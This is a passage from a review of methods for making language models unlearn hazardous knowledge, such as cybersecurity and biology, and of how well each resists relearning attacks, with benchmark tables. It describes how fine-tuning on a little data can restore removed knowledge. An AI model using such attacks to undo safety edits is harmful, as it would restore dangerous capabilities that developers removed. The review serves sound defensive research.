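| Gradient difference | 0.245 | 0.275 | 0.726 | 507 |

Forget-Retain Pruning's unlearning held up under relearning, but MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, fell sharply from 0.788 to 0.668, and the cybersecurity score was still well above guessing. Gradient difference removed more of the hazardous knowledge and kept a higher MMLU score, and relearning restored little of that knowledge. Chen and colleagues call this run degenerate and leave it out of their ranking. Its cybersecurity score was almost exactly the guessing rate, which could mean that the model no longer answered those questions sensibly. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that only sparse edits can resist this kind of relearning.

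Longer training also suggests that pruning left some knowledge in place. Chen and colleagues trained the TOFU models for ten passes over the retained and forgotten material. Extraction strength reached 0.752 in the pruned model, 0.820 with NPO and 0.999 with RMU. A model that had never learned the forgotten material reached only 0.365 after the same ten passes, so the pruned model probably still held some of that knowledge when the training began.

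### Changing directions that relearning rarely reaches

An edit can use a similar idea without selecting individual weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* divides a model's activations into directions, ordered by how much they vary across the material to forget. A few dominant directions contain most of the variation, and ordinary unlearning mostly changes those. They are also the easiest to restore. The paper's simplified theory predicts that T steps of relearning will reverse a share of the change along direction k equal to about

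1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is the variation along that direction and c is a constant. If cσₖ² is 1, five steps reverse 99% of the change. If it is 0.01, they reverse only 5%. An edit along minor directions should therefore last longer, much as an edit to rarely active weights should.

The paper's method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. It works best with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the training updates. The base method in the table, MLP Breaking, trains the MLPs to produce outputs unlike their original ones. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B on cybersecurity questions with Deeb and Roger's held-out method:

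| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

CIR produced most of the improvement, and MCU added to it. Removing the same number of random directions instead gave no further improvement, with accuracy after relearning at 37.6%. The combined method lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 12 points for Forget-Retain Pruning, although the models and relearning tests were different. Neither CIR nor MCU limits how many weights can change, so a lasting edit doesn't seem to require sparsity.

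### Editing the place where a model looks up facts

Where an edit is made may also help explain why unlearning lasts. Guo and colleagues found that edits to fact-lookup layers were unusually robust. They identified these layers by training probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, then selecting the layers where the probes' accuracy rose rapidly.

Methods that trace effects on the output tend to find later components, which turn the sport into an answer. Editing those components can block one way of giving the answer but leave the sport in the activations, so a differently worded question may still elicit it. Editing the lookup layers changes the information before later layers can use it.

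Guo and colleagues gave the lookup edits, the output-tracing edits and a random control the same number of parameters. They then retrained the edited models on half of the changed facts and tested them on the other half. The models with lookup edits relearned the original answers more slowly or not at all. Because the edits were the same size, sparsity can't explain this difference.

A more detailed method, PISCES, edits parts of individual neurons' output weights. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that neuron i adds its activation multiplied by a list of output weights, vᵢ. They use a sparse autoencoder to describe each list as a combination of features:

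vᵢ ≈ m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + …

Each w is a feature's direction and each m is its strength. To erase Harry Potter, for example, they find features that promote words from the books, check them by hand, and select the neurons where those features are strong. In each of these neurons, they set the strengths of those features to zero or a negative number and rebuild vᵢ. The other features stay, so a neuron can lose its link to Harry Potter but keep its other roles.

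In Gemma-2-2B, PISCES reduced accuracy on the erased concepts to 14.3% of its original level, compared with 15.0% for ELM, another unlearning method. Accuracy on similar subjects was 84.1% of its original level with PISCES and 53.9% with ELM. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report that PISCES was 28% to 38% more robust to relearning than leading methods.

These results are encouraging for precise edits, but PISCES differs from the other methods in much more than the number of weights it changes. A negative strength erases a neuron's link to the concept and also makes the neuron suppress it. PISCES may therefore combine removal with the kind of suppression that Yang and colleagues warn about.

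### Training knowledge into a removable part

All these methods look for knowledge after ordinary training, which doesn't control where that knowledge is stored. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposes choosing the location in advance. Its method lets selected text update only a chosen part of the network, then deletes that part after training. Concentrating the knowledge first gives a sparse edit a better chance of removing all of it.

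Cloud and colleagues ran their main unlearning test on a small model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. They added extra neurons, directed learning from stories about forests and trees towards those neurons, and then deleted them. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this worked better than leaving the labelled stories out of training. They attribute the difference to "absorption", in which neurons that have learned about forests also help with unlabelled forest stories, so the rest of the network learns less about the subject.

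When every forest story was labelled, the results were more modest. Cloud and colleagues retrained each model on 64 forest stories. After they corrected for the general damage from deleting neurons, gradient routing resisted relearning no better than RMU. Leaving all the forest stories out of the original training data worked best. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories.

A larger test used a model with 700 million parameters and targeted its knowledge of viruses. Deleting the chosen neurons at first raised the prediction loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on biology text (by 1.69). The researchers repaired the model with a little general training, then retrained it on two biology texts. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 higher than it was originally on biology text, but only 0.03 higher on general text.

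Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and several other institutions. (This is a separate study from the one on groups of neurons.) Their version, Selective Gradient Masking, sorts the training text into three groups:

| Text | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Clearly about the unwanted subject | Updates only the removable part |
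| Clearly about other subjects | Trains the rest of the network with the removable part switched off |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | Trains the whole network normally |

Training on the second group teaches the model to work without the part that the developers will delete. At the end, they set that part to zero.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed biology. The removable part contained one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer, so the deletion was a sparse edit. They then trained the model on a mixture of biology and other text, and counted the steps until it predicted biology as well as a model with ordinary training:

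| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Trained without biology or related articles | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models show how long it takes to learn most of the subject from scratch. The model trained with Selective Gradient Masking took just as long to relearn it, which is good evidence that deleting the chosen part of the model removed most of the knowledge. A small part of this resistance to relearning may have come from the model being slightly worse in general.

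Some knowledge can still leak into the rest of the network when labels are wrong. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but even the largest of these is tiny by current standards.

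The method slowed training on general knowledge by 5% to 6%. A larger practical drawback is that developers must choose the unwanted subject before pretraining, so they can't use it to repair an existing model. Shilov and colleagues measured prediction loss on ordinary biology and did not measure the ability to carry out a dangerous task. They expect the edited model to remain vulnerable to people who supply the missing information in a prompt.
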